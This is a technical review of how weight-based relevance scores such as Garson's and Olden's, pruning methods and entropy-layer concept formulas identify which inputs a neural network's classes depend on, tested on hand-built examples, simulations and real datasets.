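A smaller dataset would need more care, even if its inputs were uncorrelated. For example, it could contain all eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3, with x4 set to 1 whenever an odd number of them are 1. No two inputs would be correlated, and no input would be correlated with y. But in every row, the XOR of x3 and x4 would equal the XOR of x1 and x2, so a network could predict y perfectly from x3 and x4, the two inputs that are supposed to be irrelevant.

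## Simulated data with known answers: how weight-based relevance scores perform

Barbiero and colleagues could check their concept scores because they knew the formulas behind their eight rows of data. Ecologists have likewise used simulated data to test scores computed from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The two best-known scores use the output weights as well as the first-layer weights, so unlike a column sum of W1, they can give a separate result for each class.

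### Garson's and Olden's scores

Garson's score, from 1991, begins with each hidden neuron and calculates what share of its incoming absolute weight comes from each input. It then averages these shares over the neurons, giving more influence to neurons with a large output weight for the class:

share(h, j) = |W1(h, j)| / [|W1(h, 1)| + … + |W1(h, d)|]

Garson(k, j) = Σ_h |W2(k, h)|·share(h, j) / Σ_h |W2(k, h)|

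The scores for each class add up to 100%. Olden's score, also known as the connection-weight score, keeps the signs and does not normalise:

Olden(k, j) = Σ_h W2(k, h)·W1(h, j)

Users read a positive score as a sign that raising the input raises the output. In the hand-built network, where y is the XOR of x1 and x2 and z is the OR of x3 and x4, the scores are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
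| Garson, y | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Garson, z | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Olden, y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olden, z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garson's score is right for both classes. Olden's score misses every dependence because, as the theory section noted, the signed path products cancel.

If we add the two identical neurons that compute ReLU(x3) and feed into y with weights of 1 and −1, Garson's method gives x3 a score of 50% for y, even though x3 has no effect on y, and gives x1 and x2 only 25% each. Olden's method still gives x3 a score of 0, which is now correct.

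Both scores go wrong because they don't account for when the neurons are active. The two copies of ReLU(x3) always switch on together, so their effects cancel, but h1 and h2 are never active at the same time, so one cannot cancel the other. Garson's score is calculated as if opposite paths never cancelled, and Olden's as if they always did. In a ReLU network, Olden's score is the slope the output would have if every hidden neuron were active.

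Methods that explain one case at a time avoid this problem. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) explains that these methods start from an output class and work backwards through the network to score each input for that case. One of them multiplies each input by the derivative of the class score with respect to that input. If x1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, only h1 is active among the neurons that feed y, so x1 scores 1 for y and the other inputs score 0. These scores describe a single case, so a user has to combine scores from many cases to describe the class.

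### Different scores for the same function

Olden's score can even change sign between two networks that compute the same function. Both of these networks return the XOR of x1 and x2:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) − 2·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Their outputs also agree for all values of x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. But Olden's score for each input is 1 − 2 = −1 in the top network and −1 + 2 = 1 in the bottom one. A user would conclude that x1 lowers y in one network and raises it in the other. Similarly, the single-neuron version of OR, z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x3 − x4), gives x3 and x4 scores of 1 instead of 0.

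Garson's score depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. In a network that computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), each input scores 50%. Multiplying the incoming weight of the x1 neuron by 9 and dividing its output weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged, but x1 now scores 10% and x2 scores 90%. Olden's score does not change, because it sums the products of the weights along each path from input to output.

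Neither score uses the biases or the choice of nonlinear function. The effect of this omission is visible in an example from the documentation of NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* lists the weights of a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

| | Bias | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Output weight |
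|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

Olden's scores are −0.93 for x1 and −0.21 for x2, and Garson's are 68% and 32%. The inputs' actual effects depend on the hidden neurons' nonlinear function, which the example does not specify. With the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the bias of 13.12 keeps neuron 1's output within a few millionths of 1 for any inputs from 0 to 1. Nearly all the influence of x1 and x2 then passes through neuron 2, which has similar weights for both. If we move each input from 0 to 1 while the other is 0, x1 accounts for 54% of the combined effect. With ReLU, neuron 1 is always on and neuron 2 is always off for these inputs, so x1 accounts for 90%.

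### Versions of Garson's formula

Researchers use different formulas under Garson's name. The version above matches the one in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, which scores six inputs for two outputs. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* multiplies each first-layer weight by the output weight before calculating the shares. Within each neuron, the output weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the paper simplifies the formula to one that uses only first-layer weights.

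This simplified version has no class index. It gives each of the four inputs of the hand-built network 25% for every class, and swapping the outputs would not change these scores. It also counts an output weight of 0.001 as much as a weight of 1. Rescaling a hidden neuron does not change its scores, but this is also true of the absolute path products from the theory section, which do have a class index.

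The formula in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021) has the same cancellation. They forecast radon levels in an underground laboratory with a single-output network, so the missing class index makes no difference there. They note that Garson's original article was not available and that they took the details from later papers, which may help explain how different versions of the formula arose.

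*Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* gives another version of Garson's formula, in which the output weights keep their signs. For class z in the hand-built network, the positive and negative terms cancel in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is 0/0. A percentage reported as "Garson's" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used.

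### The 2004 simulation

A review published in 2003 compared eight methods for ranking the inputs of a neural network, using a real ecological dataset. Nobody knew the true importance of the inputs, so the review could show where the methods disagreed but not which was right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, therefore repeated the comparison on simulated data. They generated the data from numerical relationships they had defined, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one.

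The average similarity between the estimated and true rankings was 0.92 for signed path products and ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Only signed products consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the others identified the first few at most. Garson's score, the one ecologists used most, did worst. The study tested input rankings for a whole task, not whether a score can separate the inputs of one class from those of another.

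Signed products are better suited to data with mostly linear effects. If the hidden neurons have no nonlinear function, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and Olden's score for an input is exactly its weight in that sum. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* treats these products as the counterpart of the coefficients in a linear model. Logistic neurons behave almost linearly when their weighted input sums stay close to zero, so a network that uses them can fit linear data while remaining nearly linear.

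Suppose a linear network learns the relationship 2·x1 + x2. One neuron carries x1 and has an output weight of 2. Two other neurons carry x2, with output weights of 4 and −3, and all the incoming weights are 1. Olden's scores are 2 and 1, which match the true coefficients. Garson's scores are 22% for x1 and 78% for x2, because Garson's method ignores signs and adds the weights of 4 and −3 as 7. Training can easily produce a redundant pair like this, and letting the two paths cancel is always correct on linear data.

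A method can also do well on linear data and fail completely on XOR. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) proposes a score that does not use the weights. To compute it, they set one input to a fixed value in every row of the data, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. The score measures how much the average changes. On 1,000 simulated cases with true coefficients of 3 and −5, the larger score was 1.65 times the smaller, close to the correct ratio of 1.67. But if x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and y is their XOR, the average prediction is one half whether x1 is 0 or 1, so both inputs score 0. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge that strong interactions can make such averages misleading, and add a separate measure for pairs of inputs.

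### Later simulations

Olden and colleagues wrote that their results could be generalised to other data, but a later simulation contradicts this. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argues that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings. He designed his simulation to avoid them, and Garson's score did better than Olden's in every sample. His study concerned each input's contribution to a nonlinear regression function, again for the whole task.

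The two simulations need not conflict, because Olden's score works better when paths of opposite sign cancel, and Garson's works better when those paths are active at different times. A user who does not know which kind of paths a trained network contains cannot use either simulation to choose between the scores.

In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) tried a method that does not use the weights. They replaced the values of one input at a time with random ones and measured how much worse the trained network's predictions became. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, this method ranked the inputs at least as well as Olden's score. It would also identify x1 and x2 as relevant in an XOR network, because randomising either of them ruins the predictions.

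These later results have barely influenced the software documentation. R Documentation recommends Olden's score over Garson's and cites only the 2004 simulation as evidence. It describes the cancellation of opposite weights as an advantage, which holds for linear data but not for XOR. In 2018, Greenwell and colleagues repeated the claim that Olden's score outperforms Garson's in simulations, three years after Fischer had found the opposite.

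### Setting a cut-off

A ranking does not show where the relevant inputs end and the irrelevant ones begin. Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, offer a way to choose the cut-off for signed path products. They replace an input xj with two noisy copies, xj + c·Z and xj − c·Z, where Z is random noise and c sets its size. After training, each copy has its own path-product score, L⁺ or L⁻, and these combine into

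M(j) = |L⁺ + L⁻| − |L⁺ − L⁻|

If xj is relevant, the two copies should get similar scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, give M = 0.8. If xj is irrelevant, a suitable choice of c makes M equally likely to be above or below zero. The number of inputs with M below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have M above t. If 20 inputs are above t and 2 are below −t, about 2 of the 20, or 10%, are probably false discoveries. The user lowers t until this estimate reaches the highest error rate they will accept.

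Xing and colleagues report that the method kept the error rate at the chosen level on simulated and real data, and that it still found most of the relevant inputs when the inputs were highly correlated. Their score is defined for a network with one output. Controlling false discoveries also does not recover relevant inputs that signed products miss. In a network like the hand-built one, both copies of x1 could score close to zero for y, making x1 look irrelevant.

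### Relevant inputs planted among hundreds

The simulations with signed products used small networks, but users often want to pick a few relevant inputs out of hundreds. *engGNN* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. Its network classifies patients by gene activity, and the first layer has one hidden neuron for each gene. An input gene connects to a neuron only if a graph links it to that neuron's gene. One part of the network uses a graph from a biological database, and another uses a graph derived from decision trees.

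Yang and colleagues score a gene by adding up the absolute first-layer weights that leave the gene's input and those that enter the gene's own hidden neuron. They describe this as an extension of the connection-weight method, but the formula contains no output weights. It is a variant of the column sum and has no class index.

Yang and colleagues simulate datasets with 5,000 cases, two classes, and 250, 500 or 1,000 inputs. To choose the planted inputs, they select 5%, 10% or 20% of all inputs, mostly from the better-connected half of the graph, and then add every neighbour of those inputs. The class depends on a weighted sum of the planted inputs, passed through a nonlinear transformation that always increases with the sum. The true boundary between the classes is therefore linear, and the benchmark contains no XOR-type signal.

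The rankings were scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant input ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A random ranking scores 0.5. With 1,000 inputs and an initial share of 10%, engGNN reached 0.654, and a simpler version that used only the true graph reached 0.653. All the other methods, including a plain network scored similarly by its first-layer weights, stayed near 0.50.

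The same plain network classified new cases with an accuracy of 90.5% and a ROC-AUC of 0.970, but its first-layer weights hardly distinguished the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. Two methods based on decision trees ranked the inputs no better, so the use of weights is probably not the only reason for the poor ranking. The inputs in this simulation are correlated through the graph, so a model can predict the class from inputs that were not planted as relevant but carry much the same information as those that were.

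Training may also contribute little to engGNN's advantage. A gene with many links in the graph has many first-layer weights, so its sum tends to be large even if every weight is random. Well-connected genes were also more likely to be planted. Ranking genes by their number of links could therefore beat chance without any training. The seven methods in the comparison do not include the obvious control, an untrained network with the same graph.

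Yang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking is about equal to the proportion of relevant inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 20% of them initially relevant, engGNN scored 0.860. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.737, and a version of engGNN that used only the tree-derived graph scored 0.741. If these two lower-scoring rankings were again close to random, roughly three quarters of the inputs counted as relevant once the neighbours had been added, which would have made relevant inputs much easier to pick out.

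Yang and colleagues say their work could be extended to diseases with several subtypes, but finding the genes that matter to each subtype would require a different score.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

Pruning usually removes weights from a network that began with all its connections. Dynamic sparse training instead starts with a random selection of connections. At intervals, it removes some of the weights, usually the smallest, and adds the same number of new connections elsewhere. The SET algorithm adds them at random, while RigL uses the gradient of the loss to choose where they go. The weights of useful connections can grow large enough to avoid removal, so the inputs that keep many large weights might be the relevant ones.

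Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, examine two ways to score the inputs of such a network. Neuron strength is the sum of the absolute weights that leave an input, so it is the column sum under another name. Their own attribution score uses derivatives:

A(j) = Σ_k (1/n) Σ_i |∂o(k)/∂xj at example i|

In both cases, they add up the scores from every round of training instead of using only the final network.

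Calculating the attribution score produces a table with one row per class, and the sum over k then adds the rows together. Atashgahi and colleagues summed over classes because this worked best in their experiments. The sum is reasonable for choosing one set of inputs for a whole task, but it can hide an input that matters to only one class. One of their datasets has 40 classes. An input with an average absolute derivative of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest would score 1, while an input with a derivative of 0.05 for all 40 classes would score 2 and rank higher. Keeping the rows separate would require no extra computation.

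The evaluation covered 18 datasets with 2 to 40 classes. For each dataset, 100 inputs were selected, and a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) was trained on those inputs alone and tested on new data. With the attribution score, the inputs selected using SET gave higher accuracy than those selected using an ordinary dense network on 11 of the 18. The dense network did better on high-dimensional biological data and on Madelon, an artificial dataset with many noisy inputs.

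Some of these differences are very small. On the MNIST digits, accuracy was 96.24% with SET and 96.23% with the dense network, and results varied by about 0.1 percentage points between runs. SET removed 54% of the weights on average, so the main benefit was a smaller network that selected inputs about as well as the dense one.

This kind of test also measures something different from a planted-input benchmark. High accuracy shows that the 100 selected inputs contain enough information to predict the class, but not that the network depended on them, because inputs correlated with the ones it used would predict the class just as well. The test applies to the whole task, so a selection could pass it without showing which of the 100 inputs each class uses.

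### Penalising slopes instead of first-layer weights

The derivatives in the attribution score can also serve as a penalty during training. A first-layer group lasso adds up the column norms of W1. A gradient penalty instead adds up the typical size of the derivatives:

Σ_k Σ_j √[(1/n) Σ_i (∂o(k)/∂xj at example i)²]

In a linear model with one output, each derivative is the input's coefficient, so this penalty is the same as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The two penalties differ when the network has hidden neurons.

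Rescaling a hidden neuron changes the group lasso but not the gradient penalty, because the network still computes the same function. In the hand-built network, the cancelling pair on x3 raises that input's column norm from 1.41 to 2 but adds nothing to the gradient penalty, because it does not affect any output. The gradient penalty also has a separate term for each class and input, so it can discourage y from depending on x3 while allowing z to do so. A penalty on the derivative of the total loss could not do this, because the loss combines all the classes.

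The gradient penalty has a weakness with yes/no inputs. It measures the slope only at the training examples, and a network can place all of its change between them. For example, the function

5·ReLU(x3 − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x3 − 0.6)

is 0 when x3 is 0 and 1 when x3 is 1, so it follows x3 exactly. But its slope is zero at both values, and the gradient penalty for x3 is therefore zero as well. A first-layer penalty would still count the two weights on x3. Measuring the slopes at random points between 0 and 1 would close this gap, at the cost of evaluating the network on inputs that never occur in the data.

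### Continued use

Researchers in several fields still use Garson's and Olden's scores. NeuralNetTools, which computes both, had 4,867 monthly downloads according to RDocumentation's *NeuralNetTools* (2022), although the package also has other functions. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies Olden's score to a network with several layers to rank genes, and cautions that no method of this kind is a gold standard.

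Some users report results for each output separately. For a network that predicts the occurrence of many species, Olden, Joy and Death (2016) list the contributions of the environmental variables for individual species in *Appendix B. Relative contributions of the environmental variables*. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses Garson's score for two chemicals and finds that each depends most on its own electrical signal, as one would expect from a working sensor. A single ranking of the inputs could not have shown this.

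The software makes such a comparison less likely. According to Beck's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, the function for Garson's score accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output. The function for Olden's score accepts several outputs but shows only the first unless the user asks for another. With the default settings, a user with a four-class network would see a single ranking of the inputs from Olden's score and could easily mistake it for one that applies to all four classes.

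## Real datasets: pruned networks, concept scores and the stability of what they select

On real data, nobody knows in advance which inputs a class depends on. Researchers therefore judge a selection indirectly, for example by checking whether formulas built from the selected inputs predict the class and whether retraining selects the same inputs. Barbiero and colleagues applied both tests to the entropy layer and to the pruned ψ network.

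### The ψ network

The ψ network has sigmoid neurons and an L1 penalty on every layer. Halfway through training, pruning leaves each neuron with only its three or four largest incoming weights, and training readjusts these weights over the remaining epochs. Barbiero and colleagues gave each class its own ψ network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons.

Keeping only a few weights per neuron severely limits the number of inputs a class can use. With three weights per neuron, the output neuron is connected to three neurons, those to at most nine in the first hidden layer, and those to at most 27 inputs. With four, the limit is 40, because the first hidden layer has only ten neurons. Each network serves a single class, so an input with no remaining path to the output has no effect on the network's output for that class.

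To get a formula, the method writes a truth table for every neuron, including hidden ones, and merges the resulting rules. This requires rounding each neuron's value to 0 or 1, which can lose information the network uses. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value 0.4 when a patient has had a stroke and 0.1 otherwise. An output neuron with a weight of 20 and a bias of −5 turns these values into sums of 3 and −3, which clearly separates the two groups. But both 0.4 and 0.1 round to 0, so the merged rule treats the groups alike.

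### Three ways of pruning

*Logic Explained Networks* describes the ψ network's method as pruning by neuron and adds two alternatives.

Pruning by input norm computes the Euclidean norm of each column of W1, divides it by the largest norm, and removes every input whose result is below 0.5. The μ network uses this method, with a strong L1 penalty on the first layer only. Because the threshold applies to ratios between norms, shrinking the whole first layer uniformly does not change the selection, but rescaling a single hidden neuron can. The method keeps one set of inputs for the whole network, which the paper describes as a possibly severe limitation when classes rely on different inputs. A class gets its own set only if it has its own μ network.

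Pruning by example works on ReLU networks and does not change the trained weights. For a given case, it ignores the neurons that output zero. The rest of the network is linear up to its output function, so multiplying the remaining weight matrices gives a single weight for each input and class. Each class has its own row in this product, so one network is enough for several classes, provided the pruning step treats the rows separately.

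The selection can still fail when a neuron switches off. In the one-neuron version of OR, z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x3 − x4), the neuron is off in all three cases where z is 1. The weights on x3 and x4 are therefore zero in every case that the formula for z would use, even though z depends on both inputs.

Pruning by neuron can also separate classes within one network, but seeing this requires following the surviving paths through the later layers. The first-layer matrix of a shared ψ network contains no more information about classes than any other first-layer matrix.

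### The four-dataset comparison

Barbiero and colleagues used four datasets:

- MIMIC-II contains intensive-care records. The classes are patients who recover and patients who die, and there are 90 inputs.
- V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. The task is to tell electoral democracies from other regimes using 82 indices, such as freedom of expression.
- MNIST contains handwritten digits, which the network must classify as even or odd. Its inputs are ten scores from an image classifier, one for each digit.
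- CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The inputs are predicted scores for 108 attributes.

They describe a five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. Formula accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of a formula's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the classes. Fidelity measures how well the formula matches the network's own predictions. Length is the number of terms in the formula. The figures for the μ network come from *Logic Explained Networks*:

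| | Entropy layer | ψ network | μ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula accuracy, MIMIC-II | 66.9% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| Formula accuracy, V-Dem | 89.9% | 67.1% | 88.2% |
| Formula accuracy, MNIST | 99.6% | 65.6% | 99.7% |
| Formula accuracy, CUB | 95.2% | 76.1% | 93.7% |
| Fidelity, MIMIC-II | 79.1% | 51.6% | 88.4% |
| Fidelity, V-Dem | 90.9% | 69.7% | 94.7% |
| Fidelity, MNIST | 99.6% | 65.7% | 99.8% |
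| Fidelity, CUB | 99.9% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Length, MIMIC-II | 3.5 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| Length, V-Dem | 3.1 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Length, MNIST | 50.0 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| Length, CUB | 3.7 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

The entropy layer's formulas were 17 to 34 percentage points more accurate than the ψ network's, and shorter on every dataset. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the difference to the ψ network's heavy pruning and its penalty on all layers, which limit what it can learn. But the ψ networks themselves were at most five points less accurate than the networks with an entropy layer. *Logic Explained Networks* gives their accuracy as 77.2%, 89.8%, 99.8% and 91.9%. On MNIST, the ψ networks classified 99.8% of the digits correctly, but the formulas' fidelity to those networks was 65.7%. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise when the method translates the network into a formula, so the comparison provides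 little evidence about whether the pruned weights led to the wrong inputs.

The μ network is a better comparison. It comes close to the control missing from the four-input experiment, because it combines an L1 penalty with a separate network for each class and does not multiply inputs by scores. Its formulas, like the entropy layer's, come from a truth table for the whole network. Their accuracy was within five points of the entropy layer's on every dataset and higher on MIMIC-II, but they were 1.6 to 4.5 times as long. I think the entropy layer's main advantage over L1 pruning on these datasets is that its formulas are shorter, and that much of the rest of its advantage comes from giving each class its own network.

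The small differences in accuracy may be noise. The two papers report the same results for the ψ network, but one describes five folds and standard errors, while the other describes ten folds (five for CUB) and standard deviations.

### Do the same concepts come up again?

Barbiero and colleagues also measured consistency, which depends on how often the same concepts appear in a class's formula across the five folds. They included decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which select if-then rules from a larger set prepared in advance. With the μ network added, the results were:

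| | Entropy layer | ψ network | μ network | Rule lists | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 28.8% | 27.6% | 71.4% | 30.5% | 40.5% |
| V-Dem | 46.3% | 38.0% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 72.0% |
| MNIST | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 41.7% |
| CUB | 35.5% | 41.4% | 76.9% | 42.9% | 21.5% |

The papers describe this measure in words without giving a formula. It seems to be the share of folds in which a concept appears, averaged over all concepts that appear in at least one fold. If so, the lowest possible value for five folds is 20%, when no concept appears in more than one fold. Picking 3.5 of the 90 MIMIC-II inputs at random in each fold would give about 22%, so the entropy layer's 28.8% is only slightly better than chance. Random picks would give a similar figure for V-Dem and CUB. The entropy layer did better on those two datasets, but a typical concept still appeared in only about two of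 the five formulas.

This instability is notable because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their cases, before some are set aside for validation.

The perfect score on MNIST is not evidence of stable selection, because the entropy layer's formulas for even and odd numbers include all ten digits, so there was no selection to vary. This is unsurprising, since Barbiero and colleagues used a high temperature of 5 for this dataset, and at that temperature even inputs with small norms can pass the threshold.

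On CUB, the μ network was more than twice as consistent as the entropy layer, which was also less consistent than the ψ network. Longer formulas are more likely to repeat concepts, but this cannot explain the μ network's advantage on MIMIC-II. Even if all 15.8 terms were different concepts, random selection would give a consistency of only about 28%, far below the observed 71.4%. But the μ network was less consistent than the entropy layer on V-Dem, so neither method is reliably more stable.

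Consistency describes the formulas, which come after ranking and simplification, so two folds with similar concept scores could still produce different formulas. Comparing the concept-score matrices directly would show how much of the variation begins in the first layer.

### Why an accurate formula does not settle the question

The MNIST task has two perfect formulas with no inputs in common. One classifies a digit as even if it is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the other does so if it is not 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Since every image shows exactly one digit, the two agree on all correctly recognised digits, and a network could depend on either set of inputs alone. If half the training runs produced one formula and half the other, their consistency would be about 50%, even though every formula was perfect.

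The bird data probably allow many more such substitutions. To reduce errors in the attribute labels, Barbiero and colleagues marked an attribute as present for a species if at least half of that species' photographs had it, and absent otherwise. All images of a species therefore have the same labels, and a formula only has to distinguish one pattern of 108 attributes from 199 others. For the black-footed albatross, the formulas from the rule list, the ψ network and the μ network all include a hooked bill. The entropy layer's formula does not include the bill's shape and uses other attributes, such as a solid wing pattern and a belly that is not white.

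A formula, like an imitation network, can match a network's predictions while using different but correlated inputs, so high fidelity does not show that the two use the same inputs. Barbiero and colleagues label their results "out-of-distribution fidelity", but the tests they describe use held-out cases from the same datasets, where the same correlations hold.

A formula can be right about its network even if the selected inputs change from fold to fold. The network trained on one fold may depend on stroke, and the network trained on another may depend on age. Both formulas would then correctly describe their networks' functional dependence, but neither would establish which input the outcome depends on among patients.

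A method can also produce the same poor selection every time. A suppressor variable that improves accuracy may appear in every fold. When two inputs are equivalent, the one with larger values may also appear in every fold, because an L1 penalty favours it.

The formulas for MIMIC-II contain a simpler warning. Recovery and non-recovery are complements, so a classifier that is accurate on both should use the same information for both. Barbiero and colleagues print these formulas, translated here from the dataset's codes:

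- Recovery: no liver disease AND no stroke AND no malignancy.
- Non-recovery: malignancy OR (old age AND intravenous fluids outside the normal range on day one).

Of the five concepts, only malignancy appears in both formulas. A young patient with a stroke and no malignancy matches neither formula, while an elderly patient with abnormal fluids and none of the three conditions matches both. Each class has its own first layer, and training evidently left the two layers with different inputs for essentially the same problem. Users can always check complementary classes against each other in a two-class task, because it takes no extra training.

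Repeated training gives more information if the user records which concepts appear together. If stroke and age each appear in half the formulas but never in the same one, they are probably substitutes. Reporting them as alternatives would be more accurate than reporting the formula from one run.

### How pruning changes the selected concepts

Two studies of image classifiers tracked how a network's main concepts changed as pruning removed more weights. Both followed the procedure behind the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach similar accuracy when trained on its own.

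In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned networks that classify bird species and skin lesions. They pruned over 15 rounds, removing 10% of the weights in each round and training further after it. At each stage, they estimated concepts from the network's internal features and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from those concepts. They then listed the three concepts with the highest weights for each class.

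Their paper gives concept lists for ten bird species. Of the 30 concepts listed for the unpruned network, 19 were still listed with 90% of the weights remaining, 12 with 72.9% and 6 with 23%. Many replacements were similar to the original concepts. For Heermann's gull, for example, a grey back and grey as the main colour replaced a grey breast and grey underparts. Only three concepts stayed in their species' lists at all four stages: the black-footed albatross's hooked bill, the house sparrow's grey breast and the prothonotary warbler's multicoloured back.

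Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the change in concepts may explain the pruned networks' loss of accuracy. Accuracy on the birds had fallen from 84.8% to 48% by the time about 28% of the weights remained, so the late changes may just reflect a damaged network. The early changes are more interesting because removing only a tenth of the weights replaced 11 of the 30 concepts. But each stage also used a new linear classifier, and retraining the classifier on the unpruned network might have changed some of the concepts too.

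Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned 70% of the weights from a network that distinguished ten kinds of image. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.15% to 83.99%. They used CRAFT, a method that finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and estimates how much each one affects the output.

For the parachute class, the unpruned network's most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. This kind of concept largely survived pruning 10% or 20% of the weights. From 30% onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric and unrelated textures, and at 70% most of them were mixed or irrelevant. Unchanged accuracy is therefore poor evidence that pruning has preserved what a network uses.

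The evidence is limited to the researchers' visual inspection of one class. CRAFT also extracts a new set of concepts from every network, so some of the change could come from the extraction. Suwal and colleagues cite Frankle and Bau's earlier finding that a different network kept most of its human-recognisable concepts after heavy pruning.

The results of both studies are relevant to the assumption that pruning removes only what a network did not need, and so reveals the inputs it already used. When pruning alternates with retraining, the final network may have learned to rely on something else. Neither study measures relevance from first-layer weights, whose inputs in an image network are pixels.

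### How retraining changes the selected inputs

The selected inputs can also change without pruning or new data. A dataset's Rashomon set is the collection of models that fit it almost equally well. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues examined 100 small networks for each of three datasets, on diabetes, wheat varieties and adrenal tumours, and kept those whose performance was close to the average.

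Their networks have one weight matrix W, with a row for each class, followed by a ReLU and a softmax. They calculate the relevance of input j from the weights as

λ(j) = Σ_i |(WᵀW)(j, i)|

Computing WᵀW sums over the rows of W, which removes the class index. Swapping the rows of W that correspond to two wheat varieties leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the relevance scores cannot show which measurements the network uses for which variety.

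Kaden and colleagues compared these scores with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.53 for wheat and 0.80 for tumours. The correlation was lowest for wheat, although those networks were 99.7% accurate. The seven wheat inputs are geometric measurements of the same grain and probably carry much of the same information, which would give the networks many equally good ways to distribute their weights.

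On each dataset, the networks fell into two or three groups with similar relevance scores. Kaden and colleagues interpret the groups as different strategies for the same task and suggest that experts could judge which is plausible. However, the groups depended on which relevance score was used. Agreement between the groups based on weights and those based on Shapley values was 0.26, 0.09 and 0.07 across the datasets, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A clustering method can also divide a continuous range of networks into groups, so finding two or three is weak evidence of distinct strategies.

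Retraining may also understate how much equally accurate models can differ. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies models that predict concepts, then use them to predict the class. It notes that adding randomness often produces models with different weights but similar internal representations. A concept that appears in all of twenty retrained networks could therefore still be unnecessary, because there may be an equally accurate network without it that ordinary training rarely finds.

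### Later uses of the entropy layer

Later work has mostly applied the entropy layer and related designs instead of testing whether they select the right concepts. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* uses the layer to extract formulas, but Barbiero co-wrote it, so it is not an independent test. Its architecture also encourages the network to activate one concept at a time, which makes selection easier than in the four datasets above. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024) adapts the wider family of networks to malware detection, another task where nobody knows the correct inputs in advance. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the four-dataset comparison, and none of this work retrains the entropy layer many times on data with planted inputs, which would show whether its unstable choices are errors or acceptable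 substitutes.

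## Interventions: what changes when an input, a neuron or a weight is removed

A direct test of which inputs a network uses is to change one input of the trained network, hold the others fixed, and record how much each class output changes. Accurate formulas and repeated training give only indirect evidence.

### Flipping one input at a time

In the hand-built network every input is 0 or 1, so changing an input means flipping it. The table gives the share of the sixteen input patterns in which a flip changes each output:

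| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not-y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not-z | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Flipping x1 turns a match between x1 and x2 into a mismatch, or the reverse, so y changes every time. Flipping x3 changes z only if x4 is 0, which is true of half the patterns.

Swapping the network's outputs swaps the rows of this matrix, as it should. Rescaling a hidden neuron or adding the cancelling pair on x3 doesn't change the matrix, because neither alters any output. With the near-cancelling pair, flipping x3 changes y in every pattern, but only by 0.01. The average size of the change is therefore worth recording, as well as how often a change occurs.

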